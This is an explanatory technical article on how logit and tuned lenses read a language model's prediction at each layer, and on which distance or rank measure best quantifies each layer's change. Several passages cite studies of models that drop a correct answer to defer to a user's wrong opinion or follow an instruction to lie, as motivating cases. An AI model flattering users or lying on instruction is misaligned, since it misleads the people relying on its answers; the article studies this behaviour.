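# Which distance between distributions should measure how much each layer changes a language model's prediction

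## How is a prediction read at each layer, and which predictions are compared?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers of similar design. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities, but researchers can convert the intermediate outputs too. This gives one probability distribution after each layer for a single position in the text, and the sequence of these distributions is called the *prediction trajectory*.

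We can measure how much a layer changed the prediction by calculating the difference between two probability distributions. There are several ways to do this, including KL divergence, total variation and the Hellinger distance, and they can rank the same layers differently. The choice matters a lot when a model seems to favour one answer in its middle layers but gives another at the end, as may happen when it defers to a mistaken user or follows an instruction to lie.

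### From text to probabilities

At each position in the text a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). It starts out as little more than a code for the token at that position. Each layer takes the vector, together with those at earlier positions, computes a correction and adds it:

h_ℓ+1 = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector, or hidden state, on arrival at layer ℓ, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is that layer's contribution. The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The product is one score per vocabulary token, the token's *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

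p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a middle layer is to skip everything after it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, under the name *logit lens*. The method sends the hidden state of layer ℓ straight through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix:

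p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

On GPT-2 the results mostly made sense. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers often ranked the right token near the top, and the later layers refined the order. After "an aut", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". In another test, the correct continuation repeated the word "plasma", and the correct token reached the top only in the very last layers. So a late jump in the trajectory can occur in ordinary text processing, without any deference or concealment.

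The logit lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden state arbitrarily at every layer, correct for the rotation in its later computation, and still compute exactly what GPT-2 does. The logit lens would then produce gibberish. Two features of transformers make this unlikely. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a layer can easily leave most of it unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features give reason to expect roughly the same coding from layer to layer, but they don't guarantee it.

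This expectation fails for some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the *input* token. They also found that the lens can be biased. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability over a large body of text as the final layer does, even if individual predictions differed. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two average distributions, with the final layer's first, was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. So the lens's average gave tokens drawn from the final layer's average some 16 to 32 times too little probability, in the geometric mean. By the same measure, the small model Pythia 160M differs from the far larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits.

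The bias in GPT-Neo lasted until the very end of the network, and removing it must change the prediction at some point, whatever the text is about. Part of a large late step may therefore come from the removal of this bias.

### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed, the *tuned lens*, puts a trained correction in front of the logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

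The matrix A_ℓ translates from the coding of layer ℓ to that of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for whatever the skipped layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair, and the model itself stays frozen. Training starts from the plain logit lens (A_ℓ the identity) and adjusts the pair to minimise the average, over many positions in a text corpus, of

KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) = Σ_i p_L(i) · log( p_L(i) / p_ℓ(i) )

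where p_L is the model's final prediction. The target is the model's own output and not the token that really came next, so the correction has no incentive to learn things about language that the model does not know. The result had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also used the trajectories to detect injected prompts. A lens trained on a base model carried over well to a fine-tuned one: on the chat model Vicuna 13B, a lens from the underlying LLaMA model cost at worst 0.3 bits per byte of text.

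The tuned lens is trained to minimize KL(p_L‖p_ℓ), so a study that reads a model with the lens and reports this divergence is reporting the lens's remaining training loss on that text. Small values are therefore weak evidence that the model reached its final prediction at an early layer.

### How far to trust the readings on recent models

The logit lens and the tuned lens can give very different readings at early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied both to Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B and two other models. At Pythia's first layer, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. The logit lens's top tokens there were mostly rare. Gupta and colleagues interpret the frequent tokens as real early guesses by the model. To check whether the training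 loss had produced them, they retrained a lens with the weight of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the top token in a large share of early readings.

A later result makes that interpretation hard to defend. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the trained matrix A_ℓ was effectively the identity, and all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant b_ℓ. That constant is the same for every text, so the lens was ignoring the input. A lens that outputs little but a constant would favour frequent words. Gupta and colleagues' check varied how the lens learned one token, but it did not test whether the early reading depends on the text. The models differ, so this result does not refute the interpretation,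 but I think early tuned-lens steps are a poor basis for any claim about a particular prompt.

[Correction: the last clause above came out garbled. It should read "but early tuned-lens steps look like a poor basis for any claim about a particular prompt."]

In the middle layers the two lenses fail in opposite ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer, "red", required first working out "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but gave meaningless fragments below about 58% of the depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward, which displaced "Mars". Their own *Jacobian lens*, which replaces A_ℓ with the average effect of a small change in h_ℓ on the last layers, recovered both. All three lenses agreed in the last few layers. The tuned lens result is a problem for studying dropped answers, because a lens trained to match the final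 output may hide them.

A coding error can make the readings wrong even at those layers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, on Qwen3 base models, normalising twice cut the lens's agreement with the real top token from between 0.98 and 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.34. Checking that the last reading reproduces the model's output takes almost no effort.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the lens gives the correct one these probabilities at four successive readings:

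| Prompt | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Question with a user's wrong opinion | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

For now, let the difference between two predictions be the plain change in this probability.

**One step** compares p_ℓ with p_ℓ+1. In the second row the steps are 0.40, 0 and 0.70, so the largest change is in the last layer. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the KL divergence between adjacent layers of 50 models and found a median of 3.0 bits per byte, compared with 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version. They warn that logit-lens readings from shallow layers contain substantial noise.

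**The distance to the final prediction** compares p_ℓ with p_L. In the second row, its values are 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0. It rises while the model moves towards the correct answer because the final answer is wrong. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured this distance as KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) and found that, in all five models tested, it fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers.

**The sum of steps** measures total movement. In the second row it is 1.10, although the start and end are only 0.30 apart. In *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026) averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence of successive steps over the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This average tended to be higher for harder reasoning problems (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.66).

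Summing divergences across layers needs care because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A commenter on *interpreting GPT* objected to its path-like plots for this reason. Jensen-Shannon divergence also violates the rule, though its square root obeys it. Ying and colleagues use that fact to derive only a weak guarantee, that the sum over L steps is at least 1/L of the divergence between start and end. A prediction that changes in many small steps can therefore have a smaller sum than one that makes the same overall change in a single step.

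**The difference between two prompts** is the distance between the two rows at each layer, which here is 0, 0, 0 and 0.75. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed the KL divergence between plain and user-opinion prompts layer by layer, and found it negligible until a sharp rise in the late layers. This comparison needs a second prompt, but its advantage over the others is that both readings pass through the same lens at the same depth, so a change of coding between layers cannot produce a difference on its own.

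### Why no measure repairs a bad lens

Every measure in this family takes only two lists of probabilities as input. In the earlier example of a model that rotates its hidden state, if one layer applies a rotation and the next undoes it, the final prediction stays the same, but the lens shows a large change followed by a large change back. KL divergence, total variation and a comparison of top tokens would all register both changes and would disagree about their size, even though neither was a real change in the prediction.

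The opposite error occurs in real models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a stage at which a user's opinion is already in the residual stream, but in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. As evidence, it reports that copying hidden states from a plain run into a run with a misleading opinion began to shift the answer around layer 12. When the two runs differed only in the labels of the answers, copying had little effect until after layer 16. A near-zero step at layer 12 would correctly measure the change in the lens's output but would be a poor guide to what the layer did.

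In a starker case, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) trained a probe to recover the number of items from averaged hidden states. The probe was almost perfect (R² of 0.997), while the logit lens, applied to the same states, was right at most 23.4% of the time. No single position holds the averaged state, but even at the position where the model answers, the lens was right at most 41.6% of the time.

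A good reading also doesn't prove that the model uses what the lens decodes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that lens readings are correlational. They show what information can be recovered from a hidden state, but only an intervention on that state can test its role in the answer. It therefore makes sense to check the lens first, ideally by repeating the reading with a second lens, and to compare distance measures only at layers where the readings pass this check.

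## What does each probability-based measure count?

Suppose a layer changes a three-token prediction from p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), swapping the probabilities of the first two tokens. The size of this step is 0.30 in total variation, 0.227 in Hellinger distance, 0.644 in Fisher-Rao distance, 0.208 in KL divergence and 0.051 in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). These values can't be compared directly because the measures have different units and maxima. The choice of measure matters because two measures can order the same two steps differently, depending on what each one counts.

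### KL divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per token needed to compress tokens that follow p with a code designed for q. The ideal code for p uses −log₂ p(i) bits for token i, so likely tokens get short codes, and the average here is 1.295 bits per token. A code designed for q uses −log₂ q(i) bits instead and averages 1.595. The difference is 0.3 bits, or 0.208 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

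Language models train on the same quantity. The loss on each token is minus the log of the probability that the model gave it, and the average loss has two parts:

average loss of q on tokens from p = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because p itself is uncertain. KL(p‖q) is the avoidable remainder.

KL divergence is an average over tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the first argument. KL(p_L‖p_ℓ), which the tuned lens is trained to minimise, is the extra loss from predicting with layer ℓ when the tokens are drawn from the model's final output. KL(p_ℓ‖p_L) weights tokens by their probability at layer ℓ, so it gives high weight to tokens that were likely at that layer even if later layers made them unlikely. The two orders are equal in the three-token example only because q is p with two entries swapped.

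The two orders of KL usually give different values. In the earlier table of two prompts, the correct answer first rose from 0.50 to 0.90. If a single rival answer holds the rest of the probability, KL(p_1‖p_2) is 0.511 and KL(p_2‖p_1) is 0.368. The first is larger because p_1 gives the rival a probability of 0.50, while p_2 gives it only 0.10. For the late drop from 0.90 to 0.20, KL is 1.146 with the old prediction first and 1.363 with the new one first. The drop is therefore 2.2 times as large as the earlier rise in the first order and 3.7 times as large in the second. A paper that reports "the KL divergence" of a step without its order omits a choice that affects the result.

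### Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

Suppose a single prediction had to replace p half of the time and q the other half. The best choice is their midpoint m, here (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the JSD is the average extra loss from using it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a more general result. If a model cannot tell certain situations apart, it has to make the same prediction in all of them, and its loss exceeds the minimum by exactly a weighted JSD of the best predictions for the individual situations.

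The JSD also measures how well a single token shows which distribution it came from. If a fair coin flip decides whether the token is drawn from p or q, the JSD is the average information the token carries about the flip, which here is 0.074 bits (0.051 nats). The flip has only one bit of information, so the JSD can never exceed one bit, or log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The formula gives the same limit because the midpoint assigns every token at least half the probability that p or q does, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2.

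### Total variation

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ_i |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation is the amount of probability that changes hands. In the example, 0.30 moves from the first token to the second.

Total variation distance is also the smallest possible chance that a sample from p and a sample from q differ. The two predictions share 0.3 on the first token, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the third, so the samples can be drawn jointly to give the same token 70% of the time. In the remaining 30%, the sample from p must be the first token and the sample from q the second, so they differ. Independent samples would differ 63% of the time, but that figure is a poor measure of the step's effect, since two independent samples from p already differ 54% of the time.

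Total variation can be read a third way, as the most probability that any set of tokens can gain or lose. This is useful for questions with several acceptable answers, because the set can include all the ways of writing "yes", for example.

Total variation ignores where the probability went. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, reject it on this ground. Their method finds the sentence in a retrieved document that supports a model's answer: it deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. They consider a prediction of (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) and two changes to it, each of which moves 0.05 of probability to the second token:

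- The tail token loses everything, which gives (0.52, 0.48, 0.00). The top token stays the same.
- The leading token loses 0.05, which gives (0.47, 0.48, 0.05). The second token takes the lead.

Both changes have a total variation of 0.05, yet only the second would change the output of a model that always picks the most likely token. Li and colleagues prefer the JSD, but in their own example it is 0.018 for the harmless change and 0.0013 for the one that alters the output. The JSD therefore rates the harmless change as about 14 times larger. The Hellinger distance also rates it as larger, and KL divergence with the original prediction first is infinite for it. The example shows a real weakness, but every measure in this family shares it, and total variation does better here than the JSD because it scores the two changes equally. The example therefore doesn't explain the higher accuracy that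 Li and colleagues report for the JSD in their experiments.

The JSD behaves this way because it responds to relative change. The tail token lost all its probability, while the leading token lost a tenth.

### Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances

H(p, q) = √( 1 − Σ_i √(p(i)·q(i)) )

d(p, q) = 2 · arccos Σ_i √(p(i)·q(i))

Both distances depend only on the overlap of the two predictions, Σ√(pq), which is 1 when the predictions are identical and 0 when they have no token in common. In the example, the overlap is 2·√0.18 + 0.1 ≈ 0.949.

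The probabilities in a prediction sum to 1, so the vector of their square roots has length 1. Each prediction is therefore a point on a sphere, and the overlap between two predictions is the cosine of the angle between their points. Jukić and Titov (2026) describe the two distances using this geometry in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the points, divided by √2 so that its maximum is 1. The Fisher-Rao distance is twice the length of the arc between them along the sphere's surface, and its maximum is π.

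Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 increases the square root by 0.10, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 increases it by 0.02. Total variation counts the two rises equally.

Because d/2 is the angle, the two distances are functions of each other:

H² = 1 − cos(d/2), or equivalently H = √2 · sin(d/4)

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) relies on this exact relation for the outputs of language models. The sine rises throughout the range from d = 0 to d = π, so a step that is larger than another in Fisher-Rao distance is also larger in Hellinger distance. Any threshold on one distance therefore corresponds to a threshold on the other, and an experiment that only ranks individual steps would give the same results with either.

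Fisher-Rao distance (d) and Hellinger distance (H) can rank layers differently when steps are summed or averaged. Suppose that on two prompts one layer makes steps of Fisher-Rao distance π and 0, and another makes steps of 1.5 and 1.5. The first layer has the higher average Fisher-Rao distance (1.57 against 1.5) but the lower average Hellinger distance (0.50 against 0.52). This can happen only when one layer leads by no more than about 11% in Fisher-Rao distance, because the ratio H/d falls only from 0.354 for tiny steps to 0.318 for the largest possible step. Squaring H matters much more than the choice between H and d. Doubling a small step doubles both distances but quadruples H², so an average of H² depends mostly on the few largest steps.

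Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares models by tabulating the Fisher-Rao distances between each model's own predictions on the same set of contexts. The method works even when the models' hidden states have incompatible coordinates. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies the Hellinger distance to the backward calculations behind attribution maps, which mark the inputs that drove a prediction. The distance distinguished trained networks from networks with randomised weights even where their maps looked alike.

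Jukić and Titov use both distances in training. They train a "student" model to match a "teacher", which is the same model with a worked solution in its context. Under KL divergence with the teacher first, a token's influence depends on the teacher's probability, even if the student gives the token almost no probability. Under H², its influence is proportional to √(pq), which falls to zero as either probability does. On Qwen3-8B, KL training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks from 51.9% to 43.8%, JSD training left it at 51.8%, and their full method raised it to 60.5%. The full method also includes a Fisher-Rao penalty and a different optimiser, so the gain cannot be attributed to the Hellinger distance alone. A distance that works well as a training loss also may not be a good measure of how much a layer changes the prediction.

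Could one skip the square roots and use the ordinary Euclidean distance between probability vectors? Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, give a reason not to. Take two predictions that spread their probability evenly over opposite halves of the vocabulary. They have no token in common, but their Euclidean distance is 2/√n for n tokens, or about 0.009 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Their Fisher-Rao distance is at its maximum for any n. (Marchi and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so their maximum is π/2, and published values need checking for this.)

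### Which measures are metrics

A metric is zero only for identical predictions, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Total variation, Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance are metrics. KL divergence, the JSD and H² are not metrics because they violate the triangle inequality. The square root of the JSD is a metric, as *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves. *AdaSD* (2025) uses this square root to compare a small model that drafts tokens with the large model that checks them.

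The difference appears when one adds steps. In the table, a prediction over two answers moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9), first directly and then through (0.25, 0.75). KL divergence takes the earlier prediction as its first argument.

| Measure | Maximum | Metric? | One direct step | Two steps, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | none | no | 0.511 | 0.236 |
| JSD | 0.693 | no | 0.102 | 0.054 |
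| √JSD | 0.833 | yes | 0.319 | 0.325 |
| Total variation | 1 | yes | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Hellinger, squared | 1 | no | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| Hellinger | 1 | yes | 0.325 | 0.327 |
| Fisher-Rao | π | yes | 0.927 | 0.927 |

For KL divergence, JSD and squared Hellinger distance, the two-step sum is only about half the direct distance. For the metrics, the sum is never less than the direct distance. With total variation, the two are equal whenever no token's probability reverses direction, so any excess shows that some token's probability did. With Fisher-Rao distance, they are equal only if the prediction follows the shortest arc. A steady move between two answers always follows that arc, but a move among many tokens may not.

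### How tightly the measures constrain each other

A study that reports one measure often sets limits on the others. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, catalogue many of these bounds. (Their total variation and JSD are twice the ones used here, so the constants below differ from theirs.)

**KL divergence limits total variation.** Pinsker's inequality is

2·TV² ≤ KL(p‖q)

We can derive the inequality by grouping the tokens that lose probability into one outcome and the rest into another. Merging tokens discards information, so it cannot raise the KL divergence. If a and b are the probabilities of the first group under p and q, then a − b is the total variation, and the KL divergence of the merged predictions is the integral of (a − t) / (t(1 − t)) from t = b to t = a. Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, this is at least the integral of 4(a − t) over the same range, which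 equals 2(a − b)². In the three-token example, the inequality is 0.18 ≤ 0.208.

Pinsker's inequality is misattributed, according to Sason and Verdú. Csiszár and Kullback proved it, and Kemperman proved it independently a little later. Combining the bounds in Pinsker's own work gives only a version 204 times weaker.

By Pinsker's inequality, when KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) is below the threshold of 0.1 nats in *Surrogate Fidelity*, no answer's probability at layer ℓ can differ from its final value by more than 0.224. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit, because it allows a total variation of more than 1 and total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), is still useful in that range. At 3 nats, it keeps total variation below 0.975.

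A small total variation does not by itself limit KL divergence, which can still be very large or infinite. Sason and Verdú give a bound that also uses q_min, the smallest probability in q, KL(p‖q) ≤ 4·TV²/q_min, but it is of little help with language models. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so q_min is at most 1/50,257, and the bound for a total variation of 0.30 is at least 18,000 nats.

**Hellinger distance brackets total variation.**

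H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H

Both bounds follow from the factorisation |p − q| = |√p − √q| · (√p + √q). The second factor is never smaller than the first, so |p − q| ≥ (√p − √q)² for every token. Summing over tokens and halving both sides gives H² ≤ TV. For the upper bound, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same product gives TV ≤ H·√(2 − H²), which is at most √2·H. In the example, 0.051 ≤ 0.30 ≤ 0.321. The bounds are far enough apart that total variation and Hellinger distance can rank two steps differently, as they did for the three-token prediction of Li and colleagues.

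**KL divergence limits Hellinger distance and JSD.** For the Hellinger distance the bound is

2·H² ≤ −2·log(1 − H²) ≤ KL(p‖q)

*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) has a short proof. The average of log √(q/p) over tokens from p is −½·KL(p‖q). An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, which here is log Σ√(pq) = log(1 − H²). Multiplying by −2 gives the right-hand inequality, and the left-hand one holds because −log(1 − x) is at least x.

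If no token's probability differs between p and q by more than a factor of R, a result in *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) gives the reverse bound KL(p‖q) ≤ 2·(2 + log R)·H². Even for R = 1,000, this still gives a loose bound of about 18·H².

For the JSD, Sason and Verdú list an identity that gives the answer in one line. With m as the midpoint,

KL(p‖q) = 2·JSD(p, q) + 2·KL(m‖q)

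The last term cannot be negative, so JSD ≤ ½·KL(p‖q). Swapping p and q gives JSD ≤ ½·KL(q‖p), so the JSD is at most half the smaller KL divergence. In the example, the JSD is 0.051 and this limit is 0.104.

**JSD and squared Hellinger distance are nearly the same measure.**

log 2 · H² ≤ JSD ≤ H²

*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives the method of proof. Each measure is a sum over tokens of q(i) times a fixed function of the ratio p(i)/q(i). If one measure's function always lies between two fixed multiples of another's, the same bounds hold for the sums. The ratio of JSD's function to H²'s is 1 where p(i) = q(i), and falls towards log 2 ≈ 0.69 as the probabilities move apart. In the three-token example, JSD is 0.0510 and H² is 0.0515.

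So JSD and Hellinger distance can disagree about which of two steps is larger only if the steps' H² values are within a factor of 1.44 of each other. Fisher-Rao distance always ranks steps in the same order as Hellinger distance, so these three measures form one family. Choosing among them matters much less than choosing between that family, total variation and KL divergence.

### The case for KL divergence

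The first reason people give for using KL divergence is its connection to the training loss. If the KL divergence between a layer's prediction and the final prediction is 0.2 nats, the layer's prediction has 0.2 nats more loss on text sampled from the model. Developers report progress in the same units. None of the bounded measures translates into loss so directly.

KL divergence is also additive over independent parts. If the predictions at two positions in a text each change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the tokens at those positions are independent, KL divergence doubles from 0.208 for one position to 0.416 for the pair. Total variation only rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and Hellinger distance from 0.227 to 0.317. In real text the tokens depend on each other, but KL divergence still adds up if we average each later position's divergence over preceding tokens drawn from p. This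 additivity makes a rate such as bits per byte meaningful. It does not extend across layers, where, as the table showed, sums of KL divergence can mislead.

A third argument for KL divergence comes from comparing it with logit distance. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that logit distance treats every pair of tokens equally, although nearly all pairs include an implausible token. If a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", a shift in logits between those two changes the prediction. The same shift between two improbable tokens produces the same logit distance but almost no KL divergence. This is a good reason to measure probabilities instead of logits, but it also supports total variation and Hellinger distance.

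### The case for bounded measures

Users of the JSD mostly give the same three reasons: it is symmetric, it has a maximum, and it stays finite. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the JSD to measure how identity cues in a prompt alter the next token. The first token of a culturally specific film title may be likely with such a cue and almost impossible without it, which can make KL divergence arbitrarily large. The JSD result was also easy to inspect, because 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the total in the high-divergence samples that the researchers checked, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000.

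*LESS Is More* (2026) argues that JSD's bounded scale makes one threshold easier to share across positions, models and tasks. The paper studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over repeated passes, and uses a JSD threshold to decide when the prediction at a position has stopped changing. To save computation, the method keeps only the few most probable tokens in each prediction and merges the rest into one symbol. Merging never raises the JSD, and it hides any change in how probability is divided among the merged tokens.

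Li and colleagues make the argument most relevant to layers. They hold that changes at layer 7 and layer 28 cannot be compared on an unbounded scale, because a few tokens with tiny probabilities can dominate the score. They add that reversing the order of the distributions in KL divergence can change which sentence ranks first, and that nothing in their task favours either order. The first point is strong when averaging over many prompts, since a few extreme values can then decide the result. The second holds for single steps but is weaker for a prediction trajectory, where the final prediction is a natural reference.

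The one-bit maximum applies to each token, however. Li and colleagues add up the JSD over all the tokens of a response, so some of their sentences score above 20. Summed scores grow with the length of the response, so comparing them across responses requires dividing each by that length.

### Why not Wasserstein distance?

All of the measures above treat tokens as unrelated labels, so moving 0.3 of probability from "big" to "large" counts exactly as much as moving it from "big" to "small". Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, could give these two moves different values because it uses a chosen distance between each pair of tokens. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance between the two tokens, and is the smallest possible total for rearranging p into q.

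The difficulty is choosing a distance between each pair of tokens, and Li and colleagues argue that there is no standard one. One candidate is edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one token into another. It places "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", so it is useless for judging factual answers. Distances between the model's token vectors reflect meaning better, but these vectors are fixed, while a token's meaning depends on its context. The user would also have to choose which vectors to compare and how to scale them, and each choice could change the order in which the layers rank. The distances are also hard to compute and store, since a full table for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 23 billion entries.

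The simplest way to avoid these choices is to set the distance between any two different tokens to 1, but Wasserstein distance is then identical to total variation. A small refinement is easier to defend. It sets the distance to 0 between variants of the same answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", and to 1 between all other pairs of different tokens. This gives the same result as adding up the probabilities of the variants and then computing total variation, so it doesn't require a new measure.

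## What do rank-based measures count?

A rank-based measure sorts the vocabulary by probability at each layer and keeps only the order. The order often determines the output. For example, a model that always picks its most likely token writes the same text whether that token leads by 0.01 or 0.90. Changing the temperature, which sharpens or flattens a prediction, doesn't affect the order, but counting "yes" and "Yes" as one token can.

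### The measures

The simplest measure records whether the top token changed:

c(p, q) = 1 if p and q have different top tokens, and 0 otherwise

To follow one particular answer, we can use its rank instead:

r_ℓ(i) = 1 + the number of tokens j with p_ℓ(j) > p_ℓ(i)

*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracks this rank for correct answers in Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model. When the answer was a capital city, its rank levelled off between 3 and 5 and never reached 1, so a list of each layer's top token would have missed it.

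An answer's rank depends on which tokens it is ranked against. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, rank only the four option letters of a multiple-choice question, so an option chosen at random has an average rank of 2.5. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that yield to a majority, ranks answers against the whole vocabulary. For an answer of several words, it takes the best rank among the words' first tokens. This favours long answers, because each extra word adds another chance of a good rank.

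Top-k overlap compares the heads of two lists. If T_k(p) is the set of the k most likely tokens under p, then

O_k(p, q) = |T_k(p) ∩ T_k(q)| / k

Two unrelated top-10 lists from a vocabulary of 100,000 share 0.001 tokens on average, so even two shared tokens are far above chance. The measure ignores order within the list, and a token that slips from 10th to 11th place counts as much as one that falls to the bottom. A looser version checks only whether a layer's top k tokens include the final top token. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses it with k = 3. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the top three included the final top token about 40% of the time in the middle layers, and the share approached 100% after layer 21.

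Kendall's tau looks at every pair of tokens. If C pairs have the same order in both lists and D pairs have opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the head of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. It is a weighted average of the overlaps at all depths d:

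RBO(p, q) = (1 − φ) · Σ_d φ^(d−1) · O_d(p, q)

RBO models a reader who goes down both lists together and continues after each rank with probability φ. It is the expected overlap between the parts read when the reader stops. The reader gets through ten ranks on average with φ = 0.9, and two with φ = 0.5.

Suppose one layer ranks five tokens in the order A, B, C, D, E. The table compares this list with two others, each with one pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. For RBO, we assume that all the lists continue identically after the fifth token.

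| Measure | B, A, C, D, E | A, B, C, E, D |
|---|---|---|
| Top token changed? | yes | no |
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RBO, φ = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.982 |
| RBO, φ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.984 |

Neither swap changes top-5 overlap. Each swap puts one of the ten pairs out of order, so Kendall's tau treats a change in the top-ranked token the same as a change in the fourth-ranked token. Only the top token and RBO distinguish the two cases. The size of the difference in RBO depends heavily on φ, so a study that reports RBO should state φ.

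The top-token change, 1 − O_k, 1 − RBO and the number of reversed pairs all obey the triangle inequality, so the change across several layers is never more than the sum of the changes at each layer. They are not metrics on predictions, though, because two predictions with very different probabilities can rank the tokens in the same order, which makes the distance zero.

Rank-based measures need a rule for handling ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a model that computes its logits in this format will give many tokens exactly the same score. Breaking ties by token number puts tied tokens in the same order in both lists, which inflates the similarity. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this effect in search results, where breaking ties by document number instead of at random changed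 RBO enough to show at two decimal places in 10% of comparisons. One of their remedies is to average the overlap over all possible orders of the tied items.

### Why Kendall's tau fails on a full vocabulary

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs. If 100 of the tokens are plausible continuations, 99.8% of the pairs contain none of them. Swapping the top two tokens would change the model's output but lower Kendall's tau by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Randomly shuffling the less likely half of the vocabulary would lower tau to about 0.75, even though the model would almost never produce any of those tokens.

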